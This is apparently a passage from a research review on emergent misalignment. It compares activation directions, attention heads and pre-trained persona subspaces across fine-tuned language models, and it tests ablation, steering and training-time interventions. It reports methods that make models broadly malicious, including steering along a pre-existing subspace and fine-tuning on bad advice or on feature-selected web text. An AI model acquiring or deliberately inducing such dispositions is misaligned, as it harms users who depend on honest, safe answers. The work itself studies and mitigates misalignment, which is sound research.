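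Anna Soligo and colleagues made the best-known claim of this kind in 2025, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They compared models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same checkpoint on different bad-advice datasets. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarities were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

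Soligo's team also ablated one model's layer-24 direction. Ablating it at every layer reduced that model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models with different training data and LoRA set-ups removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This transfer is stronger evidence than the similarities, because a direction taken from one model changed the behaviour of another. The team cautioned that a single effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. Nadaf's sharing index was 0.90 on three published bad-advice models, against 0.11 for matched random adapters.

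In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and compared activations on harmful and harmless answers to 350 questions. The resulting directions for the finance, sports and medical models had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. Those for the legal and security models had a similarity of 0.81 with each other and about 0.7 with the medical model's. Classifiers trained to detect harmful answers in one model also worked better than chance in every other, including the model trained on insecure code.

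These similarities may partly reflect the content of the answers. All six models answered the same questions, and an answer that endorses discrimination differs in content from one that rejects it. Models that share a starting checkpoint would probably represent that difference similarly even if fine-tuning had changed them in different ways. A useful baseline would be the direction computed from the original model's activations as it reads the same answers.

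### Attention heads that three models share

Two models could also produce similar activations through different internal components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those components among the attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. To calculate the misalignment directions, they had every model read the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, all written by the medical model. They chose layer 23 for the tracing because, in each model, fine-tuning had shifted that layer's activations towards the misalignment direction on all ten validation prompts.

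To trace a head, they ran the original model on a prompt but replaced that head's output with its output in the fine-tuned model. Everything else ran as in the original. The head's score was the resulting change in similarity to the misalignment direction v at the last token of the prompt:

score = cos(h after replacement, v) − cos(h before replacement, v)

Here h is the activation at layer 23. Haseeb and Tahir averaged this score over the 50 prompts for each of the 368 heads in earlier layers, then selected the top five heads in each model. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 made the top five in all three models. If each model's five heads were drawn at random from the 368, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.001.

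Some overlap is less surprising than this calculation suggests, because all the selected heads are in the six layers just before layer 23 and may carry many kinds of change to the last token. The researchers also trained a model on good medical advice but did not rank its heads, so the shared heads might be ones that any fine-tuning on advice tends to use.

On the ten validation prompts, putting all five selected heads into the original model at once reproduced about 22% of the medical model's shift towards its direction, 48% of the finance model's and 52% of the sports model's. These heads evidently account for an important part of the change, but not all of it.

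The researchers then tested whether the heads affect behaviour. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misalignment rate | After replacing the selected heads | After replacing random heads (average) |
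|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Every selected set reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets for the same model, and coherence did not fall. The result is strong for the finance and sports models, but for the medical model the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. These rates come from only nine test prompts with 16 answers each, so the size of the effect on other questions is uncertain.

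Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured each model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one as the difference in average log-probability per token. In the finance model, this preference was 0.013 normally and −0.107 when the three heads' outputs were replaced with the original model's. With the medical model's outputs it was −0.037, which recovers 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or about 58%. When recovery was calculated for each prompt and then averaged, it ranged from 59% to 119% across the six pairings of different models.

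The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least for these fixed answers. Replacing a head's output also undoes any change that reached the head from earlier layers, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning altered these heads' own weights. Each dataset had only one training run.

### Similar activations need not mean similar weights

According to Nadaf, a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues reports that narrow fine-tuning on different tasks changes the weights within overlapping low-rank subspaces. A LoRA update of rank 32, for example, can add to a layer's output along at most 32 independent directions. If two updates use many of the same directions, the two trainings have changed the weights in related ways. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by less than 1% on average.

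Overlap in the weights does not guarantee overlap in the activations, or the reverse. In one of the rank-1 models that Soligo's team studied, the vector that the adapter adds to the residual stream had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. The effects of the two vectors became more similar in later layers, reaching 0.42 by layer 40. Fine-tuning can thus add one vector to the residual stream and produce misalignment along a rather different direction in later layers. Two trainings could likewise produce similar activations through different changes to the weights.

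### Advice and code give different directions

The models in the 2025 study were all trained on conversations in which a user asks for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li and colleagues extended the comparison to models trained on code. They used Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one of their datasets contained harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the data from one format into another. The table gives the average similarity between two models' directions and its range across layers.

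| Starting model | Training data compared | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
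| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In Olmo, the directions for the medical and financial models are about as similar as those in the 2025 study, so a faulty extraction method is unlikely to explain the low similarities. In Qwen, the similarity is 0.80 when the subject changes from medicine to aesthetic taste, but only 0.46 when the content stays medical and the format changes. When both change, there is no similarity. Format therefore seems to affect the direction more than subject does.

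The team also found that ablating a direction derived from one fine-tuned model can make a model trained on different data considerably more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The increase in the rate is harder to explain. Ablating a direction almost perpendicular to the medical one should leave the medical direction nearly intact, so the rate should change little. The insecure-code direction may include something that normally restrains misaligned answers, or the ablation may have disturbed the model in a less specific way. The reported comparison doesn't include ablating a random direction, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

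In the reformatting experiment, Li's team changed the format of the training examples while trying to keep their content the same. They turned a question about the assistant's taste in music into a request to write a function called preferred_music_style(), which returned the original answer about out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned medical advice into functions, and insecure code into answers to questions about how to write a program. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate in all the models and datasets tested, by 52.5% on average. The paper concludes that training in an advice format causes considerably more misalignment than training in a code format.

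Models may learn just as much from the code version but show it less, because the test questions are conversational and more like the advice data. As with the educational code, a model trained on harmful functions might misbehave more on prompts that resemble its training data, which would fit the same paper's finding that misalignment is stronger on prompts closer to the training data.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports the same conclusion using only behavioural evidence. Its experiments separate the subject of the training data from the task, such as tutoring a student or critiquing a piece of work. Misalignment usually remained strong when only the subject changed, but it fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects.

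This pattern may arise partly because fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every prompt. If a layer turns an input h into hW, adding ΔW to the weights changes its output by hΔW, so prompts with similar activations before fine-tuning receive similar changes. Questions that ask for advice presumably have activations similar to each other and different from those of requests to complete a program. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found moderate-to-high overlap between the changes in activations on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. A real network has many nonlinear layers, so this argument makes an effect of prompt format plausible but does not establish it.

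### Models with different architectures

Models from different families are harder to compare because position 100 in one model's activations has no fixed relation to position 100 in another's. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and found a direction in each one's activations. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers containing code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting random directions of equal size had little effect in three of the four models.

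Syed then fitted linear maps from each model's activations to every other model's and used them to translate the directions. In six of the twelve pairings, the translated direction also reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46. However, random or perpendicular directions of equal size did about as well, so the reductions may show only that the receiving models are easy to disturb.

Failing to find a shared direction across architectures doesn't prove that none exists. A linear map fitted on about a hundred prompts may be too crude to translate one between models. The measure is also narrow, since a model can answer ordinary questions with code without being malicious.

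### An honesty direction from before the fine-tuning

If fine-tuning thoroughly reorganised a model's activations, directions found in the original model should no longer work in the fine-tuned one. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave the original model 50 scenarios in which it had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. They then took the honesty direction from a linear classifier that separated the two sets of activations.

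They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and used two methods to steer it towards honesty. Both methods changed only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moved them to a fixed target along the direction, and the other reflected them across the boundary.

Fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering to the target reduced it to 24.2%, and reflection reduced it to 20.8%. The average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2 after fine-tuning and recovered only to about 61. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fine-tuning lowered the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering and reflection raised it to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above its level before fine-tuning.

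Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. The results show that the old direction still controls honesty in the fine-tuned model, but they are weaker evidence that a loss of honesty caused the misalignment. The same steering raised the MASK score of the model without this fine-tuning from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, so it seems to push either model to about the same level of honesty, whatever was wrong beforehand. The test also covered only one narrow dataset and did not compare the steering with a random direction.

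### What a shared direction can and cannot reveal

A difference of means includes everything that separates the two groups of answers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may capture style and content as well as misalignment. An example with three made-up axes, one for malice, one for the style of advice and one for the style of code, shows how much this matters.

Suppose the advice model's direction is (1, 5, 0) and the code model's is (1, 0, 5), where the first number is malice and the other two are styles. Both models have become equally more malicious, but their cosine similarity is only 1/26, or about 0.04, because their styles differ. The advice model's direction has a similarity of 0.98 with (0, 5, 0), which has the same style but no malice. Cosine similarity is therefore not a reliable measure of whether two models share a trait.

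Nadaf measured how much small subspaces from four subject areas overlapped in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on a scale where chance is about 0.0008. Subspaces separating reckless from cautious speakers overlapped by 0.513, while those separating styles, such as formal and casual language, overlapped by 0.801, so style can look even more consistent across subjects than character. The two were still largely distinct, since about 82% of the shared character subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

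The method does not always find a common direction. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of training. They trained models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as choosing animals by sex for breeding. The models then applied the same behaviour where it was wrong, for example to decisions about people at work. The team obtained separate directions for failures of gender equality, privacy and physical safety. Steering with each one produced misaligned answers more often than steering with a random vector, but the directions were nearly perpendicular to one another.

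This suggests that subtracting good answers from bad ones doesn't fully explain the high similarities among bad-advice models. The comparison isn't a clean control, because Bakman and colleagues used different questions for each kind of failure, whereas the emergent misalignment studies used the same questions for every model. Bakman and colleagues' models also rarely gave misaligned answers to the usual emergent misalignment questions, so they had no broad change in common.

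The evidence that every kind of narrow training works through the same mechanism is currently weak. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature was active after training on either insecure code or bad advice. Two trainings can share a feature even when their average directions are nearly perpendicular, as the made-up axes show, but a shared feature doesn't explain why ablating the code-derived direction made Olmo's medical model worse.

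The evidence is much better that models share a mechanism when they start from the same checkpoint and are trained on similar advice. Directions taken from one of these models reduce misalignment in another, and outputs from the same attention heads are partly interchangeable. A similar style could explain why the directions look alike, but it does not easily explain why moving them between models changes how often the answers are malicious.

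## Was the structure there before the narrow training, and does the broad change depend on it?

Models trained on similar bad advice change in similar ways internally, perhaps because the training drew on something already present in their common starting model. A direction computed from the misaligned models cannot establish this, because it is calculated from activations that exist only after the narrow training, and that training may have created the direction. Training could even have created the same direction separately in several models, since they started with the same weights and learned from similar examples.

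Adding such a direction to the original model is a little more informative. If the model then gives malicious answers, its later layers must already respond to activations along that direction, though the model may never have produced such activations in ordinary use. Soligo's team suggested that their direction already mattered for alignment in the original model, but Nadaf points out that they inferred this from how well it transferred between misaligned models. Wang's team took their features from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model, so those features existed before the narrow training, although the team needed misaligned models to decide which ones to test.

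Nadaf instead extracted a subspace from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it to disk before fine-tuning the models for the main tests. The later training therefore cannot have created whatever this subspace represents.

### One answer, two speakers

Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral instruction. The model then read that answer twice, once after a description of a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a description of a careful and helpful writer. Nadaf checked that every token of the answer was identical in the two readings, averaged the activations over those tokens in each reading, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference cannot come from the content of the answer, so it should reflect what the model has read about the writer.

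Twelve such pairs in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and programming), measured at 24 middle layers, gave 288 differences per subject. Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured them, which form a rank-4 subspace. To compare two subjects, Nadaf matched the directions in their subspaces as closely as possible and averaged the squared cosines of the angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

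The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if one plane in three-dimensional space contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they share one direction and their other directions are perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

By this measure, the average overlap of 0.513 is about 657 times what random subspaces would give. The overlap for each of the six pairs of subjects was between 0.479 and 0.545, so no single close pair explains the average. The subjects included programming, which matters because training on insecure code produced the original effect.

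Nadaf then repeated the extraction with descriptions that differed in style or topic instead of character, and combined the four subjects into one rank-8 subspace for each type of contrast. About 82% of the shared character subspace lay outside the style subspace, and about 90% lay outside the topic subspace. Nadaf had required more than 70% in both cases. Style overlapped more across subjects than character did, which is unsurprising because formal and casual language differ in much the same way in any subject. The character and style subspaces still overlapped far more than chance would predict, so the model does seem to associate a reckless speaker with a somewhat different style.

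The two readings use the same answer but different preceding descriptions, so the subspace might encode little more than whether words such as "harmful" appeared earlier in the text. The extraction also does not show that the model acts on what the subspace encodes, which only an intervention can test.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of a matrix Q are the directions to remove, each activation h becomes

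h − QQᵀh

The operation applied at every token throughout training and also blocked any training signal through those directions. Nadaf then switched it off to test the finished model. Across three training runs and 2,100 answers, the misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% for models trained without the intervention. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the intervention. Misalignment also did not appear when Nadaf used reckless advice about extreme sports instead.

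In the opposite test, Nadaf steered the original model, with no fine-tuning, along the leading direction of the subspace at the same three layers. The steering strength α was measured as a fraction of the typical activation length. As α rose from 0.10 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, the misalignment rate went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At each of these strengths, at least 98% of answers remained coherent, and a random vector of equal length caused no misalignment. At α = 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so the results at higher strengths are not informative.

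The injection results are good evidence that the original model already contained a direction able to make it broadly misaligned. They don't show that fine-tuning normally acts through that direction. That claim depends on the removal experiments, which had mixed results:

| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Rate without it | Rate with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
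| Subspace removed from activations after training, while the model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Weight updates along the subspace blocked during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | no such control |
| Only weight updates along the subspace allowed | 11.5% | 26.7% | no such control |

### Why the drop to zero is hard to interpret

The intervention that prevented broad misalignment also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The fine-tuned model gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of scored answers to finance questions without the intervention and in 0.0% with it. Nadaf had required in advance that this rate fall by no more than five points. Because the model did not learn to give bad financial advice, it had nothing to generalise, and the result does not show that generalisation from narrow to broad depends on the subspace.

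Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may itself be part of the disposition that the subspace carries. The intervention may instead have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Asking the model to write villains' dialogue would help to distinguish these explanations, and Nadaf had a set of such prompts but did not use it on this model. The model may also have learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the subspace is missing. Nadaf restored the subspace before testing, so the original cautious activations could then have overridden what the model had learned. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would check this.

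The random control also did not remove the same share of the activation, a weakness described earlier. A fairer control would remove a different subspace that the model uses equally heavily.

Removing Nadaf's subspace from an already misaligned model reduced the rate of misalignment by only 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Soligo's team removed most of the misalignment with a direction computed from a misaligned model, even when they ablated it at a single layer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and operations, but it suggests that a misaligned model relies partly on directions outside the subspace found beforehand.

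Blocking weight updates along the subspace had no measurable effect, even though the intervention covered the matrices that write most directly to the residual stream. These models learned the narrow task about as well as those trained without the block. The block can fail because a weight change in one direction can still alter what later layers compute along another. The result does mean that the subspace is a poor guide to where training changes the weights. Allowing updates only along the subspace reduced misalignment to 11.5%, but also cut the rate of bad financial advice from 80.1% to 50.7%.

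Nadaf found a larger effect with a different set of weight directions, taken from the updates of three published misaligned models. Blocking these directions during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than blocking random directions did. It also made the model much less likely to write bad characters on request. Because the directions come from models that were already misaligned, they cannot show what structure existed before the narrow training.

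Editing the weights after training was no more successful. In one test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the columns of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Injecting the same dose as before then brought the misaligned behaviour back. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to remove.

All these results come from one researcher working with one model and LoRA training, but Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide some support. They ablated a persona direction during training in Qwen2.5 models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both. In the LoRA version, it fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. This makes it less likely that such an intervention works only by preventing all learning, though the effect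 was small.

### The first training step

If fine-tuning draws on existing structure, its effect on unrelated questions might appear in the first update to the weights. Judged answers are too coarse to detect such a small change, so Nadaf measured the model's preference between two fixed answers to each question:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A rise of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

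The optimiser used in these experiments begins by moving every weight by nearly the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the training loss. Let u be the list of these directions, written as +1 or −1, and let g be the list of rates at which M changes with each weight. The product g·u predicts how the first step will change M. In a model with three weights, if u = (−1, 1, −1) and g = (0.1, 0.4, −0.2), then g·u = −0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.5. Because the result is positive, the step would make the misaligned answer relatively more likely, even though the training example concerned something else.

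Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code requested for educational purposes. The first training step on the insecure-code data favoured misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The average difference was about 7% of the effect shared by the two datasets. Nearly any real text also shifted the preference towards misaligned answers. Ordinary helpful conversations had a stronger effect than insecure code, and insecure code matched with the wrong requests had an even stronger one.

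The framing of identical code therefore makes a small difference from the first step, which fits the idea that the model treats the request as evidence about the speaker. But the first step does not distinguish harmful training data from harmless data in general. The effect measured at that step also predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of about 0.8. However, the prediction worked nearly as well for the educational data, so it mostly identified questions on which the model is easy to shift.

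Judged answers did not confirm the difference. As mentioned earlier, Nadaf's educational runs produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure-code runs.

### Spreading bad data over more subjects

When a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects, the inference account predicts more misalignment and the accumulation account predicts less. To test this, Nadaf trained a model on about 230,000 tokens of bad data divided equally among the four subjects. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. Nadaf also trained a separate LoRA adapter on each quarter of the data and added the four weight changes, which raised it by 115.6 nats. Training on a mixture of four harmless datasets raised it by 115.2 nats. Training on all the bad subjects together therefore raised it by about 13 nats more than either comparison.

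That difference is statistically clear but small, well below the 47.3 nats that Nadaf had set as a meaningful size. It also depends on the measure, because the figures above ignore the aligned answers, which also became more likely. When Nadaf used the full preference M, joint training scored 9.2 nats below the combined adapters, though still 6.3 nats above the harmless mixture.

In judged answers, the bad four-subject mixture produced 26.9% misalignment and the harmless mixture 1.0%, which confirms that the content of the data matters. Single subjects averaged 15.4%, but the difference from the four-subject mixture was not statistically reliable (p = 0.15). A mixture of only programming and finance reached 41.0%, more than the mixture of all four subjects. The log-probabilities slightly favour the inference account, but the judged answers do not settle whether adding subjects makes a model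 more misaligned.

Nadaf also tested a strong version of the inference account, in which training can shift the supposed author freely because the loss hardly changes along that direction. The loss rose as steeply as in an ordinary minimum along the weight directions that the misaligned models had used, and none of these directions was flat. Their total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. A flat loss therefore does not appear to explain why the broad change is easy to reach.

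### Traits that appear early in pre-training

Nadaf's extraction does not show whether the subspace formed during pre-training or afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows similar structure through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout pre-training. The team looked for persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. A persona vector is a direction found by contrasting a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it shows the opposite.

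A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the team gave it a description of a character called Alex and an unfinished sentence, such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They used a judge model to keep only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The team could extract usable vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. The traits may have formed earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

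Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final pre-training vectors. A direction can therefore keep some of its effect while changing considerably. The vectors also depended on how the team elicited a trait. Vectors for evil extracted from character descriptions, dialogue and stories had similarities below 0.5 to one another, yet each steered behaviour in the other formats. They are best understood as a family of related directions rather than a single evil direction.

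These effects were not always large. In the final base model, steering with the evil vectors raised the average evil score from 1.6 to roughly 12 to 14 out of 100. Most findings held when the team repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. However, evil vectors taken from Apertus before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. It is therefore clearer in OLMo than in Apertus that vectors from early in pretraining can still work after assistant training.

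In OLMo's later training, fine-tuning on example conversations made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness but not towards evil or sycophancy. The model became harder to steer towards those two traits during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Assistant training thus seems to suppress traits that pre-training has already made available. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on narrow harmful data, so their study does not show that emergent misalignment uses these vectors.

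### How the assistant relates to older characters

The assistant's own character may also have roots in pre-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways in which the roles differed. In every model, the largest difference ran between roles resembling a helpful assistant, such as reviewer, and dramatic or fantastical ones, such as bard. They then defined the assistant axis as

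assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other roles

Lu and colleagues found that the main differences between roles were represented almost identically in the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B. Both versions read the same answers, written by the assistant version, so this shows that the base model represents the differences, not that it would produce them itself. The team also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along axes taken from the corresponding assistants. When completing "My job is to", both base models then described supportive occupations such as therapist or consultant more often. The axis was therefore already associated with helpful humans before assistant training, and Lu and colleagues suggest that later training added associations such as being an AI.

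In one experiment, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the model gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. The axis is therefore not simply a scale from good to evil. Moving away from the assistant's usual character seems to make harmful behaviour possible without determining which character the model adopts instead.

The subspace Nadaf extracted overlaps with the assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing it could have prevented misalignment by disturbing the assistant character in general. Nadaf therefore removed only the part perpendicular to the assistant direction and again obtained 0.0% misalignment. This rules out that explanation, but the narrow task still vanished, so the main ambiguity remains.

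### Tracing misaligned features to web documents

If pre-training built the relevant characters, particular kinds of text should activate them. Vetter and colleagues looked for such text using sparse autoencoders for four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model separately on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and on good advice in the same subjects. Comparing the two versions let them exclude features that became more active only because the model had been learning about the subject.

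The researchers selected about 30 of the features that changed most in each model, choosing those whose descriptions seemed relevant. They then steered the well-behaved models with these features one at a time.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate after bad-advice training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
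| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, is most active on attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored one. Other effective features were less related to an evil assistant, including one for propagandistic praise and one for prescriptive views about gender. For comparison, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists of large changes. The highest coherent misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Knowing what a feature represents therefore helped the researchers find effective ones, although only a fifth of the selected features worked.

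Steering misaligned models against some of these features reduced misalignment, in one case to about 1%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reverse it across the three subjects, so training on bad advice may have acted through other features.

The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the effective features. The models' own pre-training data is not public, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political opinion. The top documents for the sarcasm features varied widely in topic but shared an ironic or cynical tone.

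To check that the documents carried the right signal, the researchers fine-tuned the corresponding model on each feature's top 1,000 documents. The targeted feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. Like OpenAI's observation that a toxic persona feature rose without misaligned answers, this shows that activating a feature is different from changing behaviour.

Training on human-written text did not induce coherent emergent misalignment. The researchers took documents for three of the features, generated a user request to fit each one, and used the original text as the answer after cleaning up its web formatting. The most misaligned model trained on these pairs had a misalignment rate of 4.6%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. Lower learning rates kept some models coherent but produced hardly any misalignment.

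When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new requests and answers based on the same documents, Gemma 3's misalignment rate reached 10.4%, and just under 10% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs derived from Gemma 3's documents produced a misalignment rate of 10.8% in Gemma 2, so the useful signal did not depend on the peculiarities of one model's feature.

The subject matter contributed to this effect, but so did the way the researchers made the pairs. Under the same training settings, pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3, so most of its 10.4% seems to come from the selected content. In Gemma 2 the figures were 3.8% and 6.3%, which leaves less than half attributable to the content. The experiment changed the format of the answers and also replaced human writers with a model, so we cannot tell which change made the synthetic pairs more effective. Human-written answers to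 real requests would help to separate the two. Wang's team used some such data with GPT-4o and saw almost no misalignment once they limited incoherence.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pre-training to the assistant role. If so, a short synthetic answer works well because it shows the assistant behaving like the character, which an essay about a villain does not do. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. They also do not establish that the features came from the retrieved documents. To show that, researchers would have to remove such documents before pre-training and see whether the features still formed.

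### Did pre-training or assistant training build the structure?

It is well established, at least in a few models, that directions able to cause broad misalignment exist before narrow training. The evidence that narrow training must use them is much weaker. Nadaf's subspace exists before narrow training, but removing it also prevented models from learning the narrow task, and models that were already misaligned kept most of their misalignment when it was removed.

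The representations involved probably come from pre-training. Directions for malicious traits appear early in OLMo's pre-training, and base models distinguish helpful roles from theatrical ones. Wang's team found the toxic persona feature with an autoencoder trained only on a base model's activations. Their version of GPT-4o without refusal training also became broadly misaligned after narrow training, so the effect does not require a model to have learned to refuse harmful requests.

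Changing the pre-training text about AI does not seem to be enough to stop narrow training from causing broad misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all four of its models, which had different pre-training data, became misaligned after each of three narrow trainings. The data for all four presumably included text about human villains and dishonest advisers, so the result does not show that pre-training is irrelevant.

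Assistant training may still determine how those ingredients affect behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to teach a model a desired character from the first token of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored only 2.8 points better than an ordinary one on a test of misaligned behaviour, but the gap was 18.2 points after both models had learned to adopt that character as assistants. Pre-training can evidently leave differences that become important only once later training connects them to the assistant.

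*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives a further hint that later training matters. Only two of the twelve open-weight models in that study became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, and models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (r = −0.60). Assistant training might concentrate good behaviour along a direction that narrow training can easily disturb. But a well-aligned model also has more alignment to lose, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for this mechanism.

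No experiment has yet traced a trait from its formation in pre-training to the same structure's role in emergent misalignment. Nadaf says the most valuable missing measurement would be to repeat the extraction on the base model or on checkpoints taken during assistant training. Fine-tuning those checkpoints on the same bad advice would show whether the structure has the same effect before a model has learned to be an assistant.

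## What happens when the features are suppressed during training?

If a model relies on a feature to generalise from narrow to broad, then a model trained without the use of that feature should learn the narrow task and stay aligned elsewhere. If broad misalignment appears anyway, the feature is not necessary for it. When Nadaf removed a subspace throughout training, broad misalignment did not appear, but the model also failed to learn the bad financial advice in its training data. This result is less informative than if the model had learned the advice and stayed aligned elsewhere.

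### Four operations that are easy to confuse

Let h be an activation, r a direction of length 1 and v a longer vector along the same line. Researchers have tried four operations during training:

- Projection is ablation applied throughout training: h becomes h − (h·r)r.
- Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait: h becomes h + αv.
- Steering away subtracts it: h becomes h − αv.
- A penalty leaves h alone but makes movement along r costly: total loss = task loss + λ × (movement along r)².

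Researchers switch projection and steering off before they test the model, so what matters is how the weights have adapted. Suppose the training answers are most probable when the activation extends 6 units along r, while in the original model it extends 1 unit. If r is the only direction that training can use, the operations have very different results:

| Operation during training | What later layers receive at the start | Position along r after training, with the operation off |
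|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Projection | 0 | 1 |
| Adding 5 units | 6 | 1 |
| Penalty as strong as the task loss | 1 | 3.5 |
| Subtracting 5 units | −4 | 11 |

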